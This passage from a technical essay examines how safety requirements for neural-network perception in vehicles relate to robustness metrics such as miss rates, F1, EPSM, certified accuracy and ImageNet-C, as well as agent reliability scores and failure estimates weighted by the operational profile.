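Dmitriev and colleagues used a threshold of 5 and a miss probability of up to 0.19, which they derived from the Poisson distribution rather than the binomial. With those values, the binomial formula gives a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴ of losing the sign, twice the limit.

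The table shows the safety benefit of a low threshold but leaves out the risk of false detections. A program that needs fewer detections to confirm a sign is also more likely to confirm one that doesn't exist, and a pilot who keeps getting false alarms may stop paying attention to them. Pai assumes that the scene contains nothing the network could mistake for a "No Entry" sign, and concedes that leaving out false detections makes the requirements too optimistic. He also assumes a working camera and undistorted images, and leaves robustness to altered or abnormal inputs for later work.

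Pai then turns the per-image limit into something a team can measure. The network's true miss rate must not exceed 0.124, and its miss rate on a test set must not exceed 0.1. A test set gives only an estimate, so Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average. The team needs at least 26,393 independent images to keep the chance that the estimate is off by more than 0.012 (half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124) to at most 1 in 1,000.

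The resulting requirement is surprisingly lenient, since a network that finds the sign in only 90 per cent of images would satisfy a system limit of 2 failures in 10,000. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues had contrasted ordinary machine-learning accuracy with failure rates many orders of magnitude smaller. Here, a threshold over 12 images lowers the failure rate by more than three orders of magnitude, but all of that improvement depends on the assumption that misses are independent.

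### When the images fail together

Twelve images taken within about a second show the same sign in the same light, against the same background and through the same windscreen dirt. If low sun hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. A network with frozen weights will usually give the same answer for two nearly identical images.

Suppose that two networks each miss the sign in a tenth of all images. The first network's misses are independent from image to image, so it loses the sign in about 5 × 10⁻⁵ of approaches. The second either detects the sign in all 12 images of an approach or misses it in all 12, so it loses the sign in one approach out of ten, which is 500 times the limit. Both networks satisfy the per-image requirement exactly, and a test on single images could not distinguish them.

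Real networks will lie somewhere between these extremes, but even partial dependence can put a system far over the limit. Suppose instead that strong glare affects 1 approach in 100. The network misses 80 per cent of images in glare and 9.3 per cent otherwise, so its overall miss rate is still 10 per cent. Even if misses are independent under the same lighting, the system loses the sign in 98 per cent of approaches with glare. Its overall probability of losing a sign is about 0.0098, which is 49 times the limit. Glare would have to occur in no more than about one approach in 6,000 to keep this system within 2 × 10⁻⁴.

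Pai acknowledges that the independence assumption is false. He maintains that the images are at least identically distributed, but this is also doubtful because the sign looks larger in each successive image. He defends the binomial model on the grounds that it serves only to set the requirements, and that a team must verify them by testing the component on realistic sequences of dependent images. He adds that random misses lie between the best behaviour (no misses) and the worst (nothing but misses), so requirements derived from random misses are the minimum that the component must meet.

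The point about verification is sound, because the first of Pai's ten requirements is the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ on lost signs, and a network whose misses cluster would fail it in a large enough test of whole approaches. But the point about random misses is unsound, because a network can meet the per-image limit and still lose far more signs than it would if its misses were random, as the second hypothetical network does. So the limit of 0.1 is useful as a design goal, but meeting it is no evidence that the system meets its safety objective.

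Another of Pai's requirements applies to the whole window of 12 images, but it does not close this gap. He sets a "tolerable miss ratio" of 0.187, the expected share of misses plus one standard deviation. Read literally, this permits 2 misses in a window but not 3. The network with independent misses would break this rule in about 11 per cent of windows, almost always without losing the sign. The network that misses all 12 images or none would break it in 10 per cent of windows and lose the sign in all of them. Counting violations would therefore make the safer network look slightly worse.

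Dependence affects the size of the test as well. The 26,393 images have to be independent, so 12 images from one approach do not count as 12, and the team needs something close to 26,393 separate approaches. Testing the limit on lost signs directly would take about 35,000 approaches without a single loss for 99.9 per cent confidence, so the per-image requirement saves little work. (Estimating failure probabilities from tests raises further problems, because the test approaches also have to match the operational profile.)

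### A good score and an undetected car

Pai can treat all misses alike because his example has one kind of sign and one consequence of missing it. A car's detection system has to find dozens of objects at once, most of which will never come near the car, so a network can score well on an ordinary metric and still miss the only object that matters.

The *F1 score* is a common measure of object detection. It combines precision P, the share of reported objects that really exist, with recall R, the share of existing objects that the system reports:

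F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If ten vehicles are present and a detector reports nine of them with no false alarms, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.9 and its F1 score is about 0.95. The F1 score is the same whether the missed vehicle is parked behind the detector's own car or about to hit it.

*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that takes the difference into account. Each object is given a *criticality*, which is how necessary it is to detect the object, and a *severity*, which is how bad a collision would be. For a vehicle on a collision course, the criticality is 1 / (1 + e^(3(t − 2.5))), where t is the time to collision in seconds. It is 0.99 at 1 second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at 4 seconds. Further terms cover near misses, vehicles approaching from behind and pedestrians, who can change direction abruptly. The severity comes from statistical models of real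 accidents that use speed and, for pedestrians, age. The product of criticality and severity determines how much a missed object lowers the safety score. The worst miss counts 16 times and the second worst 4 times, so that many correct detections cannot outweigh one disastrous error.

In one scenario from Gamerdinger and colleagues, a car approaches an intersection and its detection system fails to report a vehicle on a collision course from the left. Over 28 successive frames, the object safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, well within the range they label "high risk of fatality", while the F1 score stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. The system made the same mistake throughout, but the mistake became more dangerous as the vehicle came closer. F1 did not reflect this because it has no term for distance or time.

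Gamerdinger and colleagues used simulated sensors with adjustable errors, not a trained network, and chose this scenario to show how the two kinds of score can differ. It shows that a detector can have a high F1 score and still put people in mortal danger, but not that real detectors often do. The researchers found that the two kinds of score agree in most scenarios. Their full test covered 4,995 frames from 159 simulated scenarios, all of which involved a collision. F1 for object detection averaged 0.97, while the object safety score averaged 0.70 and fell as low as 0.02. Everyday driving involves far fewer collisions, so these averages don't indicate how dangerous an ordinary journey would be.

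The safety score is also not a probability, so a value of 0.04 does not mean that the car has a 4 per cent chance of avoiding the crash. No formula converts the score into dangerous failures per hour. A team checking a system against a quantitative safety objective could use the score to pick out the dangerous misses, but would then have to find out how often they occur in real use.

### Targets that are themselves unsettled

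A score that weights errors by their danger depends on the weights its designers choose. EPSM builds on a metric first presented in 2020 and described in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025). In that metric, an undetected object on a collision course multiplies the score by 0.9 if a crash would have almost no effect, by 0.75 if it could cause minor injuries, by 0.5 if it could cause serious injuries and by 0 if someone would probably die. Several of its developers later changed the method, partly because some of its components largely measured the same thing.

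The scores are also interpreted inconsistently. The older metric averaged 0.51 on the collision scenarios, which the text of the EPSM paper describes as representing severe accidents. But on the paper's five-grade scale, which Gamerdinger and colleagues adapted from the older metric, 0.51 corresponds to a low probability of minor injuries.

Researchers are still working out how to measure the safety of an automated vehicle as a whole, and how to break such a measure down into tests that a component can pass or fail. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) make the broader objection, in *What's Really Different with AI?*, that these difficulties do not depend on how the vehicle works inside. A car that ran entirely on hand-written rules would also meet situations that its designers had not foreseen, and its makers would also have to decide how safe is safe enough, so it would be a mistake to blame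 neural networks for the lack of a clear target.

This objection does not refute the first step of the argument, because people can need evidence that failures are rare before they agree on how rare they must be. But the objection does limit where Pai's method can be used. Pai could start from a number because aviation regulators had already set a permitted probability for each grade of severity. Nolte and colleagues start their hypothetical case study from a much looser requirement, that an automated car should obey the traffic code and pose less risk than human drivers in comparable conditions.

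In the case study, the car passes a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian between two of them is about to step into the road. The safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users. The car endangers the pedestrian if it continues along its lane too fast to brake in time. Nolte and colleagues trace this behaviour to a gap in the specification, which did not mention that parked vehicles can hide people. If a network handles perception, one remedy is to require labelled examples of hidden areas in its training data.

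That requirement addresses a cause of the danger that could not be found with Pai's arithmetic, and a developer can easily check whether the labels are there. But Nolte and colleagues deliberately left out any numerical risk assessment, so the requirement doesn't limit how often the network may miss a pedestrian. They also point out that ISO 8800, the road-vehicle standard for AI, assumes the system-level safety requirements are already set and gives no method for deriving the network's performance measures from them.

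## Robustness scores used in model development

Machine-learning researchers use robustness scores to choose between networks and between training methods. The common scores all depend on input changes chosen before the test. The argument for a gap between these scores and the requirements of safety standards rests partly on the claim that the scores do not measure how often a system will fail dangerously in use.

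### Five images and a brightness threshold

The simple network from an earlier example outputs "day" when an image's average brightness is above 50, and "night" otherwise. Suppose a car uses it to control the headlights, and a researcher tests the network on five images.

| Image | Brightness | Correct answer | Network's answer | Smallest change that alters the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny street | 90 | day | day | 40 |
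| Cloudy street | 58 | day | day | 8 |
| Shaded street | 53 | day | day | 3 |
| Country lane | 20 | night | night | 30 |
| Floodlit roadworks | 60 | night | day | 10 |

The network gets four of the five right, so its accuracy is 80 per cent. Its one error is dangerous because the car would drive past road workers at night with its headlights off.

The last column gives the *smallest perturbation* that changes the answer. For a network F and an input x, it is

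ρ(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that F(x + δ) ≠ F(x)

where δ is the change and ‖δ‖ is its size. The calculation is easy here because δ can only make the whole image brighter or darker. In a real image, hundreds of thousands of pixels can change separately. Wang and colleagues recount a proof by Katz and colleagues that checking properties of this kind is NP-complete for networks with the most common type of neuron. In practice, exact methods work only on small networks.

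Researchers therefore look for upper and lower bounds on ρ(x). An attack searches for a change to the input that makes the network misclassify it. Projected gradient descent, a widely used attack, calculates for each pixel whether raising or lowering its value would increase the network's error. It moves every pixel a small step in that direction, trims the total change back to the permitted size, and repeats. If the attack succeeds, ρ(x) can be no larger than the change it found, but a failed attack doesn't establish a lower bound, because a better one might still succeed.

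A verification method instead proves that no change up to a certain size can alter the answer. That size is the *certified radius* r(x), which never exceeds ρ(x). One such method, interval bound propagation, replaces each input with a range of values and calculates the range of possible outputs layer by layer. The calculated ranges are too wide. For example, if two neurons both pass on the same number, somewhere between 48 and 58, and the next neuron subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but the interval calculation gives a range from −10 to 10. The method can therefore fail to certify an image that is safe.

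Wang and colleagues mistakenly describe the size found by an attack as a limit beyond which every change alters the answer. Darkening the shaded street by 3 changes the network's answer to "night", but brightening it by 20 leaves the answer at "day".

Two scores for a whole test set follow from these definitions. *Accuracy under attack* is the share of test inputs that the network gets right and keeps right under every change up to a chosen size ε:

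A(ε) = share of inputs with F(x + δ) = y for every ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct answer. *Certified accuracy* is the share that the network gets right and that also have a certified radius of at least ε:

C(ε) = share of inputs with F(x) = y and r(x) ≥ ε

With ε = 5, the sunny street, the cloudy street and the country lane are still classified correctly, so the true worst-case accuracy is 60 per cent. Suppose the verification method can prove robustness only up to half of each image's true radius. It then certifies the sunny street and the country lane, for a certified accuracy of 40 per cent. A poor attack that only brightens images would miss the weakness of the shaded street and give an accuracy of 80 per cent. The true worst-case accuracy is never below the certified accuracy or above the accuracy measured under an attack.

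Researchers can average ρ(x) over the test set to get a single number without choosing ε. Here the average is 18.2, although ρ(x) is within 10 for three of the five images. Bastani and colleagues, whose work Wang and colleagues review, preferred two numbers, the share of images for which ρ(x) falls within a limit and the average ρ(x) of those images. With a limit of 10, these are 60 per cent and 7. Both include the roadworks image, which the network gets wrong and would get right if its answer changed.

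ε and the way of measuring distance are conventions. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues started in 2020, fixes both so that researchers can compare defences against attack. In its best-known ranking, for small images in ten classes, the attack may change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels. This makes the entries comparable, but nobody derived the 8 from what happens to a camera on a road. The choice of distance can also reverse a verdict. According to work by Ji and colleagues that Wang and colleagues cite, networks hardened against slight changes to every pixel did worse than undefended networks when an attack changed a few pixels by a lot.

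### Errors on corrupted images

Other tests apply a fixed list of changes instead of searching for the worst one. The best known is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made from the test images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It applies 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, artificial weather and compression, each at five severities.

Suppose the researcher simulates dirt on the lens of the headlight camera at five severities, which darken the image by 1, 2, 4, 6 and 12. The answer for the shaded street is wrong from the third severity onwards, and the answer for the cloudy street is wrong at the fifth. The answer for the roadworks image is wrong at the first four severities and becomes correct at the fifth, where the image's brightness falls to 48. The error rates are therefore 20, 20, 40, 40 and 40 per cent, which average 32 per cent.

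Hendrycks and Dietterich do not report this average directly. They divide the network's errors by those of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, so that corruptions which are hard for every network do not dominate. For corruption type c and severity s, with error rate E,

CE(c) = Σ E(c, s) / Σ E_ref(c, s), summed over the five severities

The *mean corruption error* (mCE) is the average of CE(c) over all corruption types, usually multiplied by 100. Suppose a reference network has error rates of 40, 40, 40, 60 and 60 per cent under the same lens dirt. The headlight network's corruption error is then 160 / 240, or 0.67. Under glare that brightens images by the same five amounts, the headlight network makes one error at every severity. If the reference network does equally well, the corruption error for glare is 1. The mCE is the average of 0.67 and 1, or 83 after multiplication by 100. Because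 the mCE is relative to the reference network, a score of 83 means that the headlight network makes somewhat fewer errors than the reference, not that it gets 83 per cent of images wrong.

The *performance drop* is accuracy on the original test set minus accuracy on the altered one. Lens dirt lowers accuracy from 80 to 68 per cent, a drop of 12 percentage points.

| Score | Question it answers | Who sets the changes | Result in the example |
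|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest perturbation | How little must an image change before the answer does? | The researcher picks the distance, and the attack finds the change | 3 to 40 |
| Accuracy under attack | How many answers stay right under the worst change up to ε? | The researcher picks the distance and ε | 60% at ε = 5 |
| Certified accuracy | How many answers provably stay right up to ε? | The researcher picks the distance and ε | 40% at ε = 5 |
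| Mean corruption error | How do errors on a fixed list of corruptions compare with a reference network's? | The benchmark's designers pick the types, severities and reference | 83 |
| Performance drop | How much accuracy does the network lose on a second test set? | Whoever assembles the second test set | 12 points |

Averaging over severities can hide changes in how networks rank. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers under gradually increasing changes, also tested one ImageNet-C corruption, contrast, at seven levels. The ranking of the networks changed with the level, and a single average did not reveal this. Researchers also differ in which severities they use. *WISE-ATTA* (2026), a study of networks that adapt while in use, follows earlier work in reporting results only at severity 5, the most extreme. Such results provide little information about performance in the light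 drizzle or slight blur that a camera may encounter every day.

### What the formulas leave out

No formula in the table includes the likelihood of a change, so the headlight network gets the same scores whether its lens is dirty 1 per cent of the time or half the time. A performance drop reflects likelihood only if the second test set contains conditions in the proportions that the system will meet in operation.

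A score may include a probability and still have this limitation. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) add random noise to a network's inputs and look for an error level that the network stays below with 95 per cent probability. They tried 101 noise strengths, from zero to noise as variable as the input itself. They used five data sets, two of which had only 31 observations each, and tested the networks on the observations they had trained on. The 95 per cent refers to repeated draws of noise at a strength they set, not to the chance that a sensor will produce such noise. Probabilistic robustness, the probability that a network stays correct under random changes, raises the same issue.

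The formulas also don't account for the consequences of errors. With a clean lens, the headlight network gets one image wrong, and that error, at the roadworks, is dangerous. Under the heaviest lens dirt, it gets that image right but makes two new errors, both of which switch the headlights on in daylight and are harmless. The error rate doubles even though no dangerous errors remain. The example is contrived, but the definitions of these scores don't rule out the same result in a real system.

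The scores also do not cover the rest of the system. A separate light sensor might keep the headlights on at the roadworks regardless of the network's output. The safety of the aircraft braking system from the previous section depended heavily on whether errors clustered. Accuracy under attack does not measure clustering because it treats each image separately.

### From artificial changes to natural ones

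A score could still be useful if networks that do well under artificial changes also do well under natural ones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reports the first large test of this idea, covering 204 networks and 213 test conditions. The three groups of networks it lists total only 194: 78 standard, 86 designed for robustness and 30 trained on much more data. The artificial conditions included 38 types of corruption and several attacks. The natural shifts came from seven sets of unmodified images, including ImageNetV2, a new test set that co-author Benjamin Recht and colleagues had earlier collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure.

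Taori and colleagues first had to separate robustness from accuracy. They give the example of a network that falls from 80 per cent on the original test set to 75 on a new one, and another that falls from 90 to 76. The better network on the new images has the larger drop. They therefore worked out how standard networks with a given original accuracy usually perform on the new images, and defined

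effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

where acc₁ and acc₂ are a network's accuracies on the original and new images, and β(acc₁) is the usual new accuracy of a standard network with the same acc₁. If standard networks at 80 and 90 per cent usually fall to 68 and 79, the two networks have effective robustness of +7 and −3 points. A training method could raise this figure and still lower accuracy on both test sets, so they also compared each modified network with its unmodified version on the new images. They call that difference *relative robustness*.

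Accuracy on the original ImageNet test set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly for standard networks. Among the other networks, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to artificial corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to attacks. Training on far more data helped most consistently, but the gains were small. The best result reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points, and one network trained on 300 million images gained nothing.

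Some kinds of robustness did carry over. In tests that score a network on the worst of several nearly identical video frames, networks trained to withstand attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of frames and 4.9 on another. This makes sense because the differences between neighbouring frames resemble the small changes made by an attack. But the same training had reduced accuracy so much that, for one common type of network, the attack-trained versions scored 8.5 and 0.7 points lower on the two sets than the ordinary ones. On a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, one attack-trained network gained on both measures.

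ImageNetV2 was a demanding test of whether robustness to artificial corruptions carries over to other images. It contains ordinary photographs that differ from the original ImageNet images in ways nobody has fully identified, and nothing suggests that resistance to artificial fog should help a model classify them. As Taori and colleagues conclude, the low correlation shows that averaging over many corruptions does not produce a general measure of robustness. It does not show whether performance in artificial fog predicts performance in real fog.

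Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, studied semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They compared networks' average performance on artificially corrupted images with their average performance on images captured in real bad weather, and found a strong correlation. They conclude that artificial corruptions are suitable for evaluating robustness, though some represent real conditions better than others.

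The two findings are compatible. Agnihotri's team correlated raw performance in artificial weather with raw performance in matching real weather. A network that segments clear scenes well will usually do better than a poor one in any kind of fog, so average performance could correlate strongly even if resistance to artificial fog added no information of its own. Taori and colleagues set out to remove this effect.

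Even a perfect correlation between error rates on artificial and real images would not give the failure rate in operation. Suppose three networks make errors on 10, 20 and 30 per cent of artificially foggy images. The correlation is exactly 1 whether their error rates in real fog are 1, 2 and 3 per cent or 40, 50 and 60 per cent. In either case, a developer could use the artificial test to pick the best network, but not to tell whether it is good enough for a car.

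Networks have changed considerably since 2020, and there is little newer evidence. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that earlier test sets were defined by how they differ from ImageNet. Many current networks are trained on enormous collections of web images, which may well include sketches, fog and blur, so test images that were unfamiliar to a network trained on ImageNet may be familiar to them. *LAION-C* therefore introduces new and stranger artificial distortions. These make the test difficult again, but the images are even less like anything a camera is likely to record.

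*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compared image networks trained from scratch, networks fine-tuned from an existing one, and networks trained to copy another network's attention patterns (the weights that determine which parts of an image it combines). Their ranking under natural shifts did not hold on ImageNet-C, where the fine-tuned network scored 75.5 per cent, the one trained from scratch 72.2 per cent, and the copying networks about 71 per cent. The study tested only one fine-tuned network and one trained from scratch, so the reversal could be due to chance. It also suggests that the altered images developers use in training affect ImageNet-C results. A network trained on images similar to the test corruptions may score higher without handling natural changes any better.

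### Counting adversarial examples

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) is a white paper written from the perspective of people who have to certify aircraft, trains and cars. The group behind it included engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales and the French railway company SNCF. The group observes that research on attacks and defences often reports how many adversarial examples an attack found within a given distance of the test images, and calls this "not acceptable for critical systems". It wants other metrics for comparing the robustness of networks but does not propose one.

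The white paper gives several reasons elsewhere for distrusting such counts. Failing to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists, and Delseny and colleagues report that new attacks had broken each published defence within weeks. The usual distances are poor measures of whether two images look alike to a person. Delseny and colleagues also ask whether the perturbations represent the system's operating conditions and cover the rare and difficult cases, which cannot be determined from a count of adversarial examples, however strong the attack.

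One reply is that worst-case scores suit a system that somebody may deliberately attack, because an attacker does not pick changes at random and it therefore doesn't matter how often a change occurs in nature. Taori and colleagues take this view and warn against using their results as a reason to stop studying adversarial examples, which they call a genuine security problem. The white paper excludes cybersecurity from its scope, so its objection does not apply to this use of the scores. But a real attacker need not keep changes within ε. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels drastically, and a network's accuracy under slight changes to every pixel may be a poor guide to how it will respond to the sticker.

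The other reply is that a worst-case score is a safe lower limit on performance under ordinary conditions. If no change up to ε can make the network wrong, no natural change up to ε can either, however often it occurs. This argument works for certified accuracy but not for a count of adversarial examples, because an attack that finds none may have been too weak to find the ones that exist.

The limit from certified accuracy can even become a bound on errors in use. Suppose the original test images are representative, the certified accuracy at ε is C, and a natural change exceeds ε with probability u. An error can then occur only if the image is among those without a certificate or the change is too large, so

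probability of a wrong answer ≤ (1 − C) + u

With C = 95 per cent and u = 0.1 per cent, the network is wrong on at most 5.1 per cent of images. This is enough to meet Pai's limit of 12.4 per cent for single images of a "No Entry" sign, but not his limit for whole approaches, which also depends on how errors cluster. Robustness scores can therefore have some bearing on failure rates. The bound is valid but loose, and u has to be measured separately in the operating domain. For fog, rotation or a dirty lens, which change many pixels by large amounts, u would be close to 1 for the values of ε that researchers normally use, making the bound worthless.

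### Robustness of language-model agents

Researchers have begun to apply similar scores to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser or a booking database. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define robustness as one of four aspects of reliability, alongside consistency, predictability and safety. They measure it with three ratios of the form

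R = min(accuracy under the change / accuracy without it, 1)

*Fault robustness* covers tools that fail, for instance by timing out. *Environment robustness* covers changes of format that leave the content intact, such as "2:00 PM" in place of "14:00:00" or a renamed database field. *Prompt robustness* covers instructions reworded without a change in meaning. In one example, a formal question about the population of a capital city becomes "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?". The overall robustness score is the average of the three.

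Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, as agents. The agents worked on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and work with files, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench. These 26 were left from an original 50 after other researchers found errors in 24. Another language model rephrased each instruction in five ways, with typing errors and abbreviations like those of real users.

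Most models scored close to the maximum on fault and environment robustness. Prompt robustness varied much more between models, and the newest ones generally showed modest improvement. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures well but have trouble with rephrased requests. Rephrasing greatly reduced several models' accuracy on GAIA, but most leading models lost little on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a customer-service task allows only a few sensible sequences of actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage, whereas in an open-ended web search it can send the agent in the wrong direction from the start.

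The high scores for fault robustness may partly reflect the design of the test. The test program introduces a fault into 20 per cent of tool calls. According to the published pseudocode, the program itself then retries the call up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three attempts fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so the agent receives an error in only about 2 per cent of calls. A task with 20 calls would produce at least one error about a third of the time. An agent could therefore score well even if it handles errors poorly, particularly if its tasks need few calls. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes to the environment represent only some of those that agents meet in practice.

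Like the performance drop, the ratio ignores how well the agent performed to begin with, so an agent that stays at 40 per cent accuracy scores 1. Averaging can also hide a specific weakness, since ratios of 1, 1 and 0.7 give an overall score of 0.9. Because the formula caps each ratio at 1, runs that score high by chance cannot offset runs that score low by chance, so an agent that the changes do not affect will score slightly below 1 on average.

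Unlike the standard image scores, this framework does include a separate measure of consequences. A language model reads the record of each task and looks for violations of set rules, such as refunding the wrong amount. The safety score is

safety = 1 − probability of a violation × average severity of the violations

with severity weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score, because an average could conceal rare but serious harm. This resembles the way safety engineers assess risk, and it separates a harmless failure from a costly one. But the violation rate comes from benchmark tasks, whose mix need not match what an airline's customers ask for. The number of tasks is also far too small for a strict limit. If an agent completed 26 independent tasks without a single violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as 11 per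 cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

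## From robustness scores to a probability of failure

The third step of the argument for a gap is that converting a robustness score into a probability of failure requires the operational profile. A small example can test this claim.

### The same networks in different weather

Suppose a car maker has to choose between two networks. Network A gets 0.001 of clear images wrong and 0.04 of foggy ones, while network B gets 0.004 and 0.01 wrong. If a share q of the images in use is foggy, the probability of a wrong answer is

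0.001(1 − q) + 0.04q for A, and 0.004(1 − q) + 0.01q for B.

| Share of foggy images | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.00295 | 0.0043 |
| 9.1% | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |
| 30% | 0.0127 | 0.0058 |
| 50% (plain average of the two conditions) | 0.0205 | 0.0070 |

B would score much better than A on a benchmark that gives both conditions equal weight. But A makes fewer errors in a region with 5 per cent fog, and B makes fewer only above about 9 per cent.

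However, the third step is slightly too strong, because a worst-case limit needs no profile, as with the pedestrian detector in rain. B's error never exceeds 0.01 here, so a maker who can tolerate 0.02 can accept B in any mix of weather. Using a worst-case limit for a strict target takes a lot of work, because the team has to prove the target separately in every condition.

Software engineers met the same problem long before neural networks. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Zhao therefore distinguishes debug testing, which looks for failures so that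 developers can fix their causes, from acceptance testing, which presents demands as they will occur in use. Under this distinction, a count of adversarial examples is a result of debug testing.

A team can test a higher share of hard cases than occurs in use and still get an unbiased estimate if it weights the results to correct for the imbalance, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose the car maker tests network A on 1,000 clear and 1,000 foggy images, and finds 1 error on the clear images and 40 on the foggy ones. If only 5 per cent of images in use are foggy, each foggy test image gets a weight of 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 and each clear one a weight of 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9. The weighted count is 1 × 1.9 + 40 × 0.1 = 5.9 errors in 2,000 images, or 0.00295, as in the table. The maker still has to know the profile to calculate the weights.

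### Probabilistic robustness

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a network stays correct under a perturbation that comes at random from a stated distribution. For an input x with correct answer y, it is

PR(x) = Pr(F(x + δ) = y), for a random change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) contrasts probabilistic robustness, the share of input changes that leave the answer correct, with worst-case measures, which depend on a single harmful change.

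The headlight network from the previous section classifies an image as "day" when its brightness is above 50. The picture of a shaded street has a brightness of 53, so darkening it by 3 or more causes an error, and the network fails a worst-case test on this picture with ε = 5. If every change in brightness from −5 to 5 is equally likely, a fifth of the changes cause an error, and the probabilistic robustness is 0.8. Lens dirt can only darken the picture. If it does so by 0 to 5, with every amount equally likely, two fifths of the changes cause an error and the probabilistic robustness falls to 0.6.

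Under the first distribution, three of the network's other pictures each have a value of 1. The picture of the floodlit roadworks, which the network misclassifies as day, has a value of 0. The average over all five pictures is 76 per cent, compared with a worst-case accuracy of 60 per cent.

The 2025 guide by Zhao requires only an unchanged answer, as local robustness does, so the roadworks would also score 1.

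Zhao argues that worst-case measures suit security and probabilistic ones suit ordinary operation, where the risk only has to stay below an acceptable level. This seems right, but only if the perturbations tested resemble those the network meets in operation. Of the 15 entries in the guide's table of estimation methods, 12 add random noise to the input, two use changes such as rotation, and one alters characters in a text. A robustness score of 0.999 under uniform pixel noise is not an estimate of how often the network will fail in fog.

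Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that an attack has altered, often improves robustness to random noise as well as worst-case robustness. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 networks and seven sets of images. In most cases, adversarial training improved both kinds of robustness more than methods designed for probabilistic robustness did. However, it also reduced accuracy on unaltered images and widened the gap between performance on training data and on new data.

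### Adding up the cells

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combine local robustness with the operational profile. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and calculate the probability that the network gets the next input wrong:

λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ, summed over all cells i

Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of that cell's inputs that the network gets wrong. The calculation for networks A and B has the same form, with clear and foggy weather as the two cells.

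Their main example comes from a challenge set by the rail company Siemens Mobility. Each input is a point in a square, described by two numbers between 0 and 1, and the network assigns it to one of two classes. If the classes stood for red and green traffic lights, mistaking red for green would be the dangerous error. The method can count such errors separately, although the example counts both kinds of error. The method has four steps.

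1. Choose the cell size. All inputs in a cell should have the same correct answer, so Zhao and colleagues looked for the points with different labels that lay closest together. This gave a separation of 0.004013, and they cut the square into 250 × 250 cells with sides of 0.004.
2. Estimate the profile. They placed a small smooth bump on every recorded point and added up the bumps, a technique called kernel density estimation. The height at a cell's centre, multiplied by the cell's area, gives Opᵢ. This step needs no labels.
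3. Estimate the errors in each cell. The label of any recorded point in the cell serves as the correct answer. If labels conflict, λᵢ is set to 1, the most cautious value. In an empty cell, the network's own most common answer counts as correct. They then drew random points from the cell and counted the errors.
4. Multiply and add. They also combined the uncertainties of all the estimates into a variance V, from which the upper limit at 97.5 per cent confidence is λ + 1.96√V.

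They applied the method to the Siemens points, two other artificial sets of points, and two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They had to take shortcuts with the image collections.

| Data | Error on the test set | Plain average over cells | Average weighted by profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
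| Sparse artificial points | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense artificial points | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

The profile changed the estimate considerably in two of the five cases. It raised the estimate for the Siemens points because many of them lie near the border between the classes, where the network tends to err. For MNIST, it cut the estimate by about two thirds.

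Zhao and colleagues note that ordinary test error also estimates λ, provided the test set follows the profile. Yet for the sparse points, the figure in the test-set column is almost ten times the weighted one. They explain the low cell averages by the networks' robustness on these simple data. The treatment of empty cells probably contributes too, because a network that is consistently wrong throughout an empty cell gets the same score as a perfect one. Consistent with this, the disagreement is much smaller for the dense points, where more cells contain a label.

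The estimates for images err in the other direction. They include random noise around each image, which a real camera may not produce. This could explain why the weighted figure for CIFAR-10 is nearly three times the test error.

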